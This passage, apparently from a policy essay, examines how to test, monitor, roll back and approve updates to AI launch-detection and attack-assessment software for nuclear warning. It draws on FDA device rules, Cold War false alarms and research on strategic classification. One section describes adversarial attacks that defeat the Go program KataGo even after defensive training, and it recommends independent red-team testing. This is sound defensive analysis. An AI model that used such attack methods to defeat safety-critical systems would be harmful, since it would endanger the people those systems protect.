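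Some missiles may also be harder to detect than others. If type B has a faint plume, the satellites may not record enough information for any software to detect more than 55 per cent of its launches. Training that concentrates on the worst type would then keep focusing on type B, with little to gain, while detection of other types got worse. Konti and colleagues avoid this by training on excess loss, the gap between a group's error and an estimate of the lowest error achievable for it. On medical data sets, this reduced the error on the worst group by up to 79 per cent compared with other methods.

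Excess loss is a sensible guide to where retraining could help, but it would be a misleading pass mark, because an enemy benefits equally from a missed launch whether or not better software could have detected it. But if the board set the minimum for type B as high as 80 per cent, every version in the table would fail, and the old one would stay in service at 50 per cent. A reasonable rule would set the minimum near the best level the engineers have reached and require the remaining weakness to be reported to the commanders, who might cover it with another sensor.

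Even then, the pass marks apply only to the missile types on the list. An enemy's new missile is not on it, and the system's sensitivity to it is unknown.

### Research on people who game classifiers

Banks, universities and employers face a milder version of the same problem. In *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers*, Huang, Alkarmi and Liu (2026) define strategic classification as the study of people who change what a classifier records about them to get a better decision. They distinguish gaming, which improves only the recorded features, from real improvement. People tend to game a classifier when that is easier than really improving. Huang and colleagues report that earlier research found no way to end gaming by improving the classifier alone.

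The choice of features can still help. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bank that predicts whether applicants will repay a loan. A higher income may make someone more able to repay, while more education may only correlate with repayment because both depend on social background. If the bank uses income, applicants have a reason to earn more, and earning more makes them safer borrowers. If it uses education, they may get a certificate that doesn't improve their finances.

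Góis and colleagues prove that a classifier based only on causes can classify without error once people have adapted enough, provided that hidden factors leave the outcome uncertain only within a limited range. Without this condition, they find that the causal classifier holds up better when people adapt but ignores information that might have been useful before they did. Their experiments use synthetic data.

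The theorem does not apply directly to missile launches, because a hot plume is an effect of a launch and not its cause, but its practical lesson still holds. A missile must burn a great deal of fuel to cross an ocean, whereas a state can easily change the date of a launch. A detector that relies on the physics of the burn should therefore hold up better than one that has learned when and where launches usually happen. Ideally, a state could avoid detection only by not launching, which is what the defender wants.

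Older experiments with the board game Go show that testing a system against known attacks may reveal little about how it will handle new ones. KataGo plays far better than any human, but researchers had found a strategy that beat it. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) studied a version that had been trained against this strategy and no longer lost to the original attacking program. They then trained the attacker further, and its win rate rose from 0 to 92 per cent. In another experiment, they alternated between training the attacker and the defender for nine rounds. The final defender usually beat the attackers from earlier rounds, but a new attacker, trained with less than 5 per cent of the defender's computing power, beat it in 81 per cent of games at one setting.

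A change plan that tested only against known attacks would have approved those defenders. A better plan would also give an independent team a fixed amount of time and computing power to look for weaknesses in each new version, and would block the release if the team found a serious one. Tseng and colleagues use a similar measure, the amount of computing needed to train an attacker that wins. The plan would also fit the Federation of American Scientists memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, which calls for simulated attacks on AI in nuclear command systems and on the people who operate it. The board can set the team's limits in advance, as the template requires, but passing would show only that this team found no serious weakness within those limits.

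### How states have adapted to surveillance

In the early 1960s the Soviet Union began to develop missiles that would travel part of the way around the Earth in a low orbit, partly to defeat the interceptors that the United States was expected to build. The missiles could also approach from the south, outside the coverage of the main American warning radars, which faced north. Retraining a radar program, however good its record on northern routes, could not have extended the radar's view. Infrared satellites, which the United States put into service in the early 1970s, reduced the problem by detecting the launch itself, whichever way the missile then flew. A change plan could not have authorised such a remedy, because it covers only a limited set of changes to one device.

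The FDA asks makers of medical devices whether they will remove obsolete data from their collections. Data from a scanner that no longer exists can safely go, but the engineers of a warning system should be slower to discard data on an abandoned weapon or route, because an adversary may return to it. The Soviet Union gave up its orbital missile as part of the SALT II arms control agreement. In 2021, China tested a system that combined a similar orbital path with a hypersonic glider, although it described the flight as a spacecraft test. Some developers of malware detectors retrain on old and new samples together so that the model can still recognize earlier patterns.

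States also adapt to what they learn about surveillance. In 1995 American satellites detected what looked like preparations for a nuclear test in India, and American diplomats raised the evidence with the Indian government. India did not test until May 1998, and American intelligence agencies gave no warning when it did. Indian officials had carefully concealed the preparations, and the earlier exchange had given them some idea of what the satellites could reveal.

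These cases differ in how much time the defender had. The Soviet orbital missile took most of the 1960s to develop, long enough for American engineers to respond. A state that already owns two types of missile can switch between them in an afternoon. Motive is also hard to establish. The intercontinental missile made the Arctic bomber radars far less useful, but the Soviet Union had other reasons to want a faster weapon. A test score becomes just as misleading when an enemy hits the detector's weak point for an unrelated reason as when it does so deliberately.

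### Publishing the tests or keeping them secret

For a medical device, the FDA recommends a public summary of the planned changes, the tests and the performance each change must reach, except for trade secrets. This helps the device's users. For example, a doctor who reads that an alarm often misses deteriorations in patients with pacemakers can check on those patients more often.

If the operator of a launch detector published the same kind of summary, an enemy could use it to choose which missile to launch. In the example above, an enemy who picked type A or B at random would face about a 70 per cent chance of being detected after the update. An enemy who had read the test results would choose type B and cut that chance to 40 per cent. The operator has good reason to keep the results secret.

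Secrecy also makes mistakes in the plan harder to catch. An outside statistician who saw the plan could point out that a test of the average hides the loss on type B, but a small group with security clearance might miss this for years. Hruby and Miller recommend that the United States publish its research on making AI fail-safe in such systems, as long as this does not endanger national security. Realistic evaluations are harder to share because they may need highly sensitive military information, as the Federation of American Scientists memo notes.

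Hiding a classifier does not always protect it either. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) analyses an operator who judges a long series of people, each of whom may alter their features. People who cannot see the current rule respond to past rules. Some then alter their features even when it cannot help them, which makes the cases more confusing for the operator. In some settings, the worst-case number of mistakes rises by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − γ), where γ measures how long people remember old rules. This factor is ten when γ is 0.9.

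That model depends on the operator learning the correct answer after every case, as a bank eventually does when a borrower repays or defaults. A warning operator has no series of nuclear attacks to learn from. Shao and colleagues therefore give a reason to doubt the general claim that secrecy helps, but they don't justify publishing a launch detector's scores.

One workable compromise is to publish the method and keep the results secret. The operator could announce that every missile type has its own minimum and margin, explain the statistics, and describe how it separates test data from training data. Only cleared reviewers would see the list of types, the scores and the pass marks, though attack warning has no outside regulator like the FDA to appoint them. Worst-case pass marks would also make a leak less harmful. If a detector finds 75 per cent of one type and 74 per cent of the other,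 an enemy who steals the figures gains almost nothing.

### Adversaries in medicine and enemies who know too little

Medicine also has adversaries who adapt. Some providers bill insurers for more serious conditions than their patients have, and they can change their claims when insurers change their checks. Researchers have also shown that small, deliberate changes to a medical image can make a model misread it. If a device's output affects payments, its maker should consider worst-case tests too, and the FDA's questions about challenging cases allow for such tests.

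Insurers lose money when such changes occur, but they can recover because they can audit a sample of last year's claims, find the new kind of fraud and retrain their software. The operator of a warning detector faces an opponent with a strong motive to adapt, but has no sample of past nuclear attacks to audit.

An enemy may also know too little to exploit a weakness. It cannot try out attacks on a warning detector, whereas malware authors can try their programs on public detection tools, and the attackers in the Go experiments could consult the defending program as often as they liked. A wrong guess could bring nuclear retaliation, and the enemy may own few type B missiles or need them for something else. The worst case is therefore a pessimistic estimate of what would happen.

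But an enemy could benefit from the update without knowing about it, or even about the software. An engineer who knows that type B has a faint plume can guess that any infrared detector will have trouble detecting it. If the enemy chooses type B for that reason, the update still lowers the chance of detection from 50 to 40 per cent.

The engineers can calculate how confident they would have to be in the enemy's ignorance. Suppose type B made up only 5 per cent of the test set, and an enemy who knew nothing would use the two types in the same proportions. The update would then have the better average, 96.91 per cent against 96.55. Let k be the probability that the enemy attacks only with type B. The update gains 0.36 points if the enemy does not do this and loses 10 points if it does, so it is worse overall when

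10k > 0.36 × (1 − k)

which means when k is above about 3.5 per cent. A board that approved the update because the detector was secret would have to be more than 96 per cent sure that the enemy would not single out type B.

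## Monitoring the detector after an update

An update can pass every test in a change plan and still fail in service, because an enemy has found its weak point or because the tests left something out. The update procedures, the last component of the modification protocol, must therefore explain how the operator will notice a failure and what will happen next. The operator of a warning detector could count false alarms but would learn almost nothing about the attacks it would miss.

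### What the FDA expects and what hospitals can deliver

The FDA wants makers to track adverse events separately for each update, so that a rise after a release stands out. It asks how often they will check for changes in performance, how they will notice if performance declines in one group of patients, and how they will respond to unforeseen risks. It also asks how they will track wrong diagnoses that are not serious enough to count as adverse events. If an update performs badly, the maker may need to roll the devices back to the previous version.

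Suppose an update to the intensive-care alarm passes its test by luck and detects 85 per cent of deteriorations instead of 90. In a network with 20 deteriorations a day, it misses three a day instead of two. With the same error and power as in the release test, the maker would need about four weeks of records to notice the drop. By then the new version would have missed about 28 more deteriorations than the old one. Those extra misses are serious, but the maker can stop them by rolling back the update.

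This calculation assumes that hospitals record every deterioration correctly and soon, which they often don't. Epic Systems, which makes electronic health records, supplied hundreds of American hospitals with a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021, after hospitals had been using the model for years, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent check covering about 38,000 hospital stays. The model detected only 33 per cent of sepsis cases, although it raised an alarm in 18 per cent of stays, and 12 per cent of those alarms were true. The researchers could find the problem because the records contained about 2,500 real cases of sepsis.

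Successful treatment distorts such records. Suppose 100 patients would deteriorate without help, the alarm detects 90 of them, and staff treat 60 of those early enough to prevent any recorded deterioration. The records then show 40 deteriorations, of which the alarm detected 30, so its measured sensitivity is 75 per cent. If staff become faster and prevent 80 deteriorations, measured sensitivity falls to 50 per cent, although the software has not changed. A rule that required rollback below 70 per cent would then withdraw a good alarm because staff responded to it faster. The maker could reduce this distortion by silencing the alarm for a random group of patients, but few hospitals would agree to that.

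A model's usual accuracy score can also stay steady while its risk estimates get worse. *Beyond P-Values* (Chakraborty, 2026) cites studies of sepsis models whose calibration worsened during the Covid pandemic, meaning that their predicted risks no longer matched the share of patients who became ill. The models still ranked patients from low to high risk about as well as before, so the accuracy score barely moved. In a simulation, Chakraborty keeps that score near 0.83 for a year while the average gap between predicted and actual risk grows from 2 to 12 percentage points. Monthly calibration checks would flag the model in month 6. The figures are artificial, but any hospital with outcome data could run the same check. If an attack assessor put the risk of attack at 2 per cent, its operator would have no outcomes to compare with that estimate.

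A monitoring plan that reviews only alarms will not find missed cases. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) discuss this problem in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, for AI models that grade medical notes written by other AI models. In their constructed example, the grading model agrees with clinicians on 90 of 100 notes, and five of the 10 disagreements are unsafe notes that the model passed. With that level of agreement, the model's sensitivity could be 90 per cent, if 50 notes are unsafe, or zero, if those five are the only unsafe ones. They therefore want clinicians to review a random sample of unflagged cases without knowing the model's verdict.

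Reporting to the regulator is also limited, because someone has to notice the harm, connect it with the software and file a report. In a 2025 paper in *npj Digital Medicine*, Boris Babic and colleagues examined the FDA's adverse event database for about 950 AI devices and judged it insufficient for assessing their safety. Medicine therefore sets a lower standard than the FDA's questions suggest, though most of its failures come from not collecting evidence that exists.

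### What a quiet decade can show

Abou Mrad and colleagues also want developers to state which changes their monitoring can detect, and how quickly. A warning operator can work this out in advance for missed attacks.

Suppose a new version of an attack assessor goes into service and ten years pass without a missed attack. Let a be the chance of an attack in that time, and s the software's sensitivity. The operator sees a missed attack only if an attack occurs and the software fails to report it, so

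P(no missed attack) = 1 − a(1 − s)

If the chance of an attack in a decade is 1 in 1,000, the probability of a decade without a missed attack is 99.999 per cent for a detector with 99 per cent sensitivity and 99.91 per cent for one with 10 per cent sensitivity. An observer who began with even odds between the two sensitivities would be 50.02 per cent confident in the higher one after such a decade. Reaching 95 per cent confidence would take about 33,000 years without a missed attack. About three attacks would be likely in that time, and the evidence would come from the detector's response to them.

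If the observer knows that nobody attacked during the decade, the decade provides no evidence about the software's sensitivity, because there was nothing to detect. By contrast, an intensive-care alarm with a sensitivity of 99 per cent has an 82 per cent chance of detecting all 20 deteriorations in a day. An alarm with a sensitivity of 10 per cent has practically no chance of doing so, so one day without a miss would be enough to distinguish between the two sensitivities.

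Even if good warning deters attacks, peace cannot show whether last year's update was better or worse than the version it replaced. Deterrence depends on what an enemy believes about the system, so peace may be some evidence of the system's reputation. But if retraining lowered the system's sensitivity without the enemy's knowledge, the enemy would be deterred as before.

### The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980

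False alarms leave a record. The best public one comes from two investigations of NORAD, one by Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater and one by the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), which audits the government for Congress.

Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) describe three levels of response in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. Duty officers evaluated unclear data in a missile display conference. If NORAD's commander saw a possible threat, a threat assessment conference brought in senior officers and could start measures to protect the bombers. A missile attack conference would have included the president, but nobody had ever called one. They list four threat assessment conferences in 1979 and 1980.

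On 3 October 1979 a radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, detected an old rocket body about to fall out of orbit, and the warning system mistakenly reported a submarine-launched missile. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) recounts that Colonel William Odom, an aide to the president's national security adviser, received a call at four in the morning and wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes. The Air Force later replaced the radar, but GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) warns that similar errors could recur because no designer can cover every exception.

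The second conference came on 9 November 1979, when exercise data reached NORAD's live displays. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* attributes this to a technician who loaded a training tape by mistake. Officers checked with the radar sites, which had detected no attack. NORAD had been testing software on the same system it used to watch for missiles. It then built a separate test centre for $16 million, which opened in September 1980. This alarm is the most instructive of them for anyone planning updates, because the danger came from the testing itself.

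The third conference, on 15 March 1980, concerned real missiles. In *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, Odom (1980) told his superior that a Soviet submarine force had fired four missiles from near the Kuril Islands for training, and that the possible paths of one covered Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. A perfect launch detector would have reported the same four launches, but officers did not know at first where one missile was going.

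The alarms of early summer 1980 came from a faulty chip in the equipment that sent NORAD's messages to other command posts. NORAD tested these lines constantly by sending a message in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip replaced some zeros with twos at random. At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, a display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, showed two submarine-launched missiles and, 18 seconds later, more. Bomber crews started their engines, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off. Officers soon concluded that the data were wrong, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and different command posts were receiving different numbers.

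NORAD installed an update within days. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) records that engineers changed the program to recognise a repeat of the error. They also set the computers up as they had been on 3 June, hoping to reproduce the fault. They reproduced it on 6 June, the false data went out again, and the bomber crews started their engines a second time. The new software did not immediately identify the error it was meant to catch. Engineers had written the update quickly to deal with one known failure, and its first real test was on the live system.

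Later fixes were more thorough. NORAD changed the line-test message so that it no longer looked like an attack warning, added checks for corrupted messages, and gave its own officers a display of what it was sending to the other command posts, which they had been unable to see. Under most conditions, Strategic Air Command's duty officer was to compare NORAD's data with data straight from the sensors before alerting crews. These changes dealt with the faults that investigators had found, but GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, a summary of testimony from 1985, notes that false reports continued.

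### The alarms of 1983 and 1995

The five missiles in the Soviet alarm of September 1983 turned out to be sunlight on clouds. Stanislav Petrov had reason to doubt the warning because it showed so few missiles and he knew the system was new and little tested. He did not report an attack. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, adds that Petrov's superiors reprimanded him for departing from procedure. By later accounts, engineers reduced the problem by checking the satellites' reports against those of another satellite in a different orbit. A monitoring plan that counted only alarms that reached national leaders would have missed this clear failure of the detector.

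On 25 January 1995, a Russian radar detected a rocket that scientists had launched from Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crew. The rocket looked enough like a submarine-launched missile that officers alerted President Boris Yeltsin, who opened his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Analysts still disagree about how dangerous the moment was. The failure was in communication between offices, and the remedy was better notice of launches. In 2000, the United States and Russia agreed to share warning data at a centre in Moscow, but it never opened.

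In the Kuril and Norwegian cases, the rockets were real and the sensors reported them correctly. In November 1979 and June 1980, the sensors detected nothing. Only the alarms of October 1979 and September 1983 began with a sensor system that mistook something else for a missile. The operator of a retrained detector would therefore have to record the cause of each false alarm as well as its date, because otherwise a false alarm from a failed chip could trigger the rollback of a good update.

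### How often serious false alarms occur

A count as small as four leaves a wide range of possible rates. If the alarms are independent and their underlying rate is constant, the Poisson distribution gives the range. For four observed events, the 95 per cent interval for the expected number is 1.1 to 10.2. Hart and Goldwater give their other conference counts for the 18 months to the end of June 1980, and dividing by 1.5 years gives

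0.7 to 6.8 threat assessment conferences a year

GAO lists 6 June as a fifth conference, which would raise the interval to between 1.1 and 7.8. But the White House memo from that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), places the incident below this level, so the correct count is probably four. Excluding the real launch of March 1980 from those four gives an interval of 0.4 to 5.8.

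The choice of period causes a larger error than the count. Congress investigated these months because they had several alarms, so their alarm rate was probably higher than average. Hayes reproduces a count of six such conferences over roughly eight years, which gives an interval of 0.3 to 1.6 a year. The June 1980 alarms also shared a cause, so treating every alarm as independent makes the intervals too narrow.

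Serious false alarms are so rare that if an update raised their rate from one a year to two, the operator would need about 16 years to detect the change with the error and power used earlier. Less serious events are more frequent, so a change in their rate can be detected much sooner. In 1979 NORAD held 78 display conferences to evaluate possible threats, and a doubling from that level could be detected in about 11 weeks.

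The table applies the same test to different counts. The first row assumes 144 usable launches a month, as before, and the last uses the quiet decade's chance of attack.

| What the operator counts | Usual level | Level after a bad update | Time needed to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed launches | 1% of launches | 5% of launches | About six weeks |
| Conferences on a possible threat | 78 a year | 156 a year | About 11 weeks |
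| Threat assessment conferences | 1 a year | 2 a year | About 16 years |
| Missed attacks | 1% of attacks | 90% of attacks | Tens of thousands of years |

More conferences need not mean a worse detector, so the operator would have to interpret the counts with care. In the first half of 1980, NORAD held 69 conferences on possible threats, almost as many as in the whole of 1979. Routine conferences rose even faster, from 1,544 in 1979 to 2,159 in those six months. Officers called some of the routine conferences because someone had moved or reconfigured a sensor.

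Monitoring requires at least keeping records, and NORAD did not always do so. Before June 1980, it kept no records of false data caused by its own computers and communications. Its spokesmen guessed that this happened two or three times a year. Outsiders know even less. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* explains that a six-second false warning on 28 May 1980, caused by the same faulty equipment, became public only decades later, in a declassified memo.

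### When the response changes the outcome

A correct medical alarm can look false afterwards because the doctor acted on it and prevented the harm it predicted. If a government acts on a false attack alarm, it could provoke a real attack, which would make the alarm appear correct.

Suppose an assessor wrongly reports an attack at 3:00. The government believes it and launches its own missiles at 3:10. The other side detects them and fires back at 3:20. Anyone who later labels the alarm by whether missiles arrived that morning will count it as true. Exact launch times would reveal the mistake, but only if the records and someone able to examine them survived.

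Smaller responses can have the same effect. If bombers disperse after a false alarm, the adversary may put its own forces on alert. Software that uses those forces' activity as evidence would then report a higher risk, and its earlier alarm would seem justified. Retraining the software on that record would teach it to give similar alarms more weight. To prevent this, engineers should label each alarm using only evidence recorded before anyone responded to it.

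A correct warning issued before a launch could later look like a false alarm. If a government detects real preparations and moves its forces to safety, the enemy may call off the attack, and the record will contain an alarm with no attack after it. This problem does not arise for a launch detector, because a ballistic missile already in flight can't be recalled. It would affect any software that tried to predict attacks, and the operator could not correct for it by silencing a random share of the warnings, as a hospital could at least in principle.

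### Rolling back an update

Rollback can work after a false alarm. After the false alarm of 6 June 1980, NORAD switched from its main computers to a standby system while the investigation continued. A change plan for a launch detector could specify such a step in advance, such as returning to the previous version if engineers trace three false launch reports from a single month to the software.

Rolling back an update after a missed attack is too late. The maker of the intensive-care alarm accepts that the alarm may miss some deteriorations before monitoring shows that an update has made it worse. The operator of an attack assessor would discover the problem when the first warheads exploded, and restoring the previous version would not help the people they hit. The attack might also target the command centre responsible for restoring it.

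A better safeguard for launch detection is for the operator to keep the old version running beside the new one and show officers every launch that either reports. If retraining has made the software worse at detecting some missile, the old version may still report it in time. However, officers would have to deal with false reports from both versions, and the old one would become less reliable as sensors changed. The safeguard would help less with attack assessment, because two versions trained on the same simulated raids would probably miss the same attack.

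A plan that responds only to false alarms also creates a bias, because each false alarm gives engineers a reason to make the software more cautious, but no missed attack gives them a reason to make it more sensitive. In War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue*, Frank Nuño and Vaughn Standley describe a similar pressure in the system that detects nuclear explosions from space, and insiders call the result "the silent sensor syndrome". As with the satellites and radar, waiting for several sensors to agree means missing more real events. Three independent sensors that each detect 90 per cent of events will detect 99.9 per cent if any one of them can raise the alarm, but only 73 per cent if all three must agree.

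An enemy could exploit the bias. Nuño and Standley warn that operators will hesitate to declare an emergency after a series of false alarms, which an enemy may have caused on purpose. An enemy who knew the rollback rule could also cause false alarms to bring back an older version with a known weakness. The plan should therefore require any change made after a false alarm, including a rollback, to pass the tests for missed launches as well.

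### Learning from launches, exercises and near misses

The best reply to these difficulties is that a warning operator gets far more feedback than the absence of attacks suggests, mostly from ordinary launches. A background note in the National Security Archive's collection puts Soviet test launches at about 50 to 60 a year around 1980, and duty officers quickly dismissed most of them. A few looked threatening long enough that Strategic Air Command alerted crews or started engines. Such cases test detection, tracking and the officers' judgement on real data.

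To find missed launches, engineers can again start from launches known from other sources. The random reviews that Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend would reveal much less. By the zero-failure rule, a review of 299 random recordings that finds no missed launch shows only that fewer than 1 per cent of recordings contain one. A system that examines 100,000 images a day could still miss launches in almost 1,000 of them.

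Exercises show how people respond, including whether officers question software that reports nothing. But Nuño and Standley write that planners script large exercises months ahead and usually begin them with rising political tension, so crews rarely practise for an attack that comes without warning. They recommend surprise exercises by a team that imitates the enemy. These would train officers better, but the team would still have to invent the attack.

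Near misses are harder to judge. March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991) argue in *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* that organisations can learn from very rare events by examining each in detail, collecting different interpretations, and working out how it might have ended otherwise. The investigation of the June 1980 alarm did much of this. Several laboratories examined tarnish on the failed chip's pins and ruled it out as the cause. An Air Force team checked more than 3,000 wires and corrected errors that had not yet caused any trouble.

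The same event can support opposite conclusions. March and colleagues point out that a near-collision between aircraft is evidence both of danger and of the pilots' ability to avoid collisions. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the system as a whole had worked in June 1980, because people recognised the false data and took no irreversible action. GAO's auditors wrote that the false messages had nearly caused an international crisis, and in 1985 GAO testified that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". A change plan could avoid some of this disagreement by stating beforehand which events count as failures, whatever their outcome.

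Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of accidents and false warnings in the American nuclear forces, gives reasons to doubt that organisations will learn even when the lesson is clear. Officers may hide errors to avoid blame, and their superiors may treat a lucky escape as proof of good design. On 28 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a radar station in New Jersey reported a missile from Cuba heading for Florida. A satellite had come into view while a test tape was running, and the operators confused the two. A similar error occurred in 1979, when test data entered NORAD's live system.

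In all of these near misses, the system or its operators suspected an attack that was not happening, so even better investigations would teach engineers only about false alarms. A near miss of the opposite kind would be a real attack on North America that the system almost failed to report. The closest available substitute is a real launch that the satellites reported late or that only the radars detected, and engineers should investigate such launches as thoroughly as NORAD investigated its chip. This could show why a detector overlooks a missile, but not whether an assessor would recognise the first missiles of an attack as an attack.

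## Assessing the impact of a change and deciding who may approve it

In the impact assessment, the last part of a change plan, the maker argues that the planned changes are worth their risks. The FDA asks the maker to compare each changed version with the unchanged device, discuss the benefits and risks of each change, explain how the tests will keep the device safe and effective, describe how one change affects another, and state the combined effect of all the changes. The engineers of a launch detector could write much of this, but they would have trouble weighing benefits against risks, because a serious warning error does a different kind of harm from a medical one.

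### Filling in the five points

Suppose the engineers plan to retrain the classifier on recordings of solar glare to halve its false launch reports, and also to adapt it to images from a new satellite.

Comparing the glare update with the original is routine, since both versions can process the same recorded launches. The satellite update is harder to compare because the original version may not handle the new images properly. The engineers can use launches that both an old and a new satellite recorded, and give each version the images from the satellite it was designed for, but the difference in scores will then reflect the sensor as well as the software.

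The FDA includes unintended bias among the risks. In medicine, this usually means that a device works less well for some patients. A launch detector might work less well for some missiles or at some hours of the day. Retraining the software on glare could make it miss real launches close to the sun's reflection, and a state can choose to launch at an hour when the reflection is near its missiles.

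The engineers then have to name a test that controls each risk. They can do this for missed launches and false launch reports. But in the worst outcomes, a government fails to respond to an attack or responds to one that isn't happening. These outcomes depend on the radars, the officers and the president as well as the software, so no test of the detector covers them.

The two changes may also interfere with each other. Suppose the original version detects 95 per cent of launches, and either change alone lowers this to 94. If the losses added up, both changes together would give 93. But the glare update may cause the software to filter out brief flashes, and the new satellite may revisit each area so often that a real launch first appears as a brief flash. The combined version might then detect only 87 per cent, and the engineers would have to test the combination to find this out. Ten optional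 changes allow 1,024 possible versions, which is a good reason to keep the list short.

The FDA also asks how a change affects the rest of the device. An intensive-care alarm interacts with few other components, whereas the American nuclear command system has more than 200 components, according to the Federation of American Scientists memo. Even 200 components form almost 20,000 pairs. Most pairs never interact, but engineers cannot tell which ones do by testing only their own component. Shanahan warns that a flawed model's errors could spread through linked systems, including intelligence and conventional systems outside the formal nuclear chain. He writes that no current model or simulation can capture the whole enterprise in a real crisis, and that exercises and wargames are crucial but insufficient.

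The same difficulty affects the last point, the cumulative effect. Suppose a report passes through five programs in turn, and an update to each makes it lose 2 per cent of the real events it receives. Each set of reviewers sees a small loss, and no single team has the data to work out the total. If the programs lose events independently, the total loss is about 9.6 per cent of the events that used to get through. If they all tend to lose the same faint events, it could be as low as 2 per cent.

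Officers may also check each report less carefully if an update makes false reports rarer. The Federation of American Scientists memo recommends testing AI systems together with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure. Strategic Command could run such tests in its exercises, and a change plan for warning software should require them.

### Spread harm and single catastrophic harm

An update to a hospital alarm might prevent five deaths per thousand patients but cause two, perhaps because staff who answer the extra alarms neglect other patients. Over 10,000 patients, it would prevent about 50 deaths and cause about 20. The net saving would vary by chance, but would usually be between 14 and 46 lives, so the hospitals can count on a benefit. The patients who die are not the ones the update saves, but nobody knows beforehand who will be in either group, and each patient's risk of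 death falls by 0.3 percentage points. If the maker was wrong and the update instead caused five deaths per thousand patients and prevented two, withdrawing it after 2,000 patients would limit the net loss to about six lives.

Now consider a warning update that halves false attack alarms and lowers sensitivity by an unknown amount, d. Let f be the number of serious false alarms a year before the update, q the chance that one of them leads to a mistaken nuclear war, and a the yearly chance of a real attack. Finally, let r be the extra harm from missing an attack, as a multiple of the harm from a mistaken war. The update is worth making if

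(f ÷ 2) × q > a × d × r

The left side is how much the update reduces the yearly chance of a mistaken war, and the right side is the harm it adds through missed attacks, measured on the same scale. The table shows the largest acceptable loss of sensitivity, assuming one serious false alarm every ten years and r = 1, meaning both disasters are equally bad.

| Chance that a false alarm leads to war | Yearly chance of an attack | Largest acceptable loss of sensitivity |
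|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 50 points |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 5 points |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.5 points |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.05 points |

The answer varies a thousandfold across these guesses, none of which is absurd, and the engineers cannot measure the loss they would have to compare with it.

The value of r depends more on strategy than on software. Nuño and Standley write in War on the Rocks that a surprise first strike could destroy land-based missiles, bombers on the ground and command centres that an enemy can target. A government that plans to launch its missiles before they are hit loses a great deal if the warning fails, while one that relies on submarines to retaliate later loses less. If r were 0.1, every figure in the table would be ten times larger, and any loss of sensitivity, however large, would be acceptable in the first row.

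Averages can guide a decision about a single event. People sensibly insure houses that will probably never burn down, and Nuño and Standley define risk as the likelihood of an event times its impact. But an insurer has records of thousands of fires and can correct its prices after a bad year, and a hospital can correct its estimate from results. A board that misjudged q or a would have no such results to learn from, and might not get a chance to correct its mistake.

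The formula also treats the chance of an attack as fixed, although a change to warning software could alter it. Shanahan writes that the mere perception that a state is putting AI into its nuclear command system could be destabilising. A rival might raise the readiness of its own missiles if it thought that American warning systems had become too quick to report an attack, or lower it if it believed that false alarms had become rarer. The FDA's five points have no obvious place for such reactions. They also do not cover how the harm would be distributed, and most of it could fall on people in another country who have no part in the approval.

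Shanahan thinks there may be no better case for the precautionary principle than AI in nuclear operations. This is strong advice about adding a learned component where none exists, but it is less helpful for an update, because rejecting the update leaves in service a version that produces twice as many false alarms.

### Who can refuse an update

The FDA, which neither makes nor uses the devices, can authorise a change plan only if it concludes that the device, including each listed change, is safe and effective or substantially equivalent to one already on the market. For devices that need its most demanding form of approval, it must also refuse the plan if the maker's production methods break the quality rules. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the law waives a new application for a change under the plan only if the device remains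 safe and effective, so following the plan is not enough on its own.

The clearest public evidence of who controls changes to American warning software is still Strategic Command's 2011 instruction, which assigns that control to the command's own missile warning office and its boards. It is unclear who would have the final say over a learned component today.

One candidate to approve changes is the Nuclear Weapons Council, in which senior officials from the defence and energy departments coordinate work on the nuclear arsenal. Congress clarified the council's oversight role in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *Summary*, 2025). But the council endorses military requirements and settles trade-offs between programmes, which is very different from releasing a software update. According to the Federation of American Scientists memo,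 it also lacks members who specialise in AI.

The memo proposes that several defence offices and the nuclear weapons agency write a standard risk assessment. Strategic Command and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which is already responsible for testing AI in the department, would then carry it out. This would be an improvement, since no such standard exists, according to the memo. However, Strategic Command would be helping to judge systems it wants to use, and no agency outside the defence and energy departments could refuse one.

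The people who build warning software may still be somewhat separate from the people who accept it, because outside suppliers do much of the building. Nuño and Standley described in 2018 how this separation can fail. In the programme that detects nuclear explosions from space, suppliers of sensors and ground equipment sometimes also did the systems engineering, which means deciding what the system needs. Regulations forbid this conflict of interest, because a supplier in that position tends to require more of its own products. Their example concerns explosion detection, but a company that retrained a launch detector and also set its pass marks would have the same conflict.

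The Pentagon does have a testing office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, that reports to the defence secretary and not to the services that buy the equipment. A draft law from the Senate Armed Services Committee would have this office check that military AI works in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The same article reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two thirds. It is also uncertain whether the draft would cover warning software.

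### What American law says about AI in nuclear command

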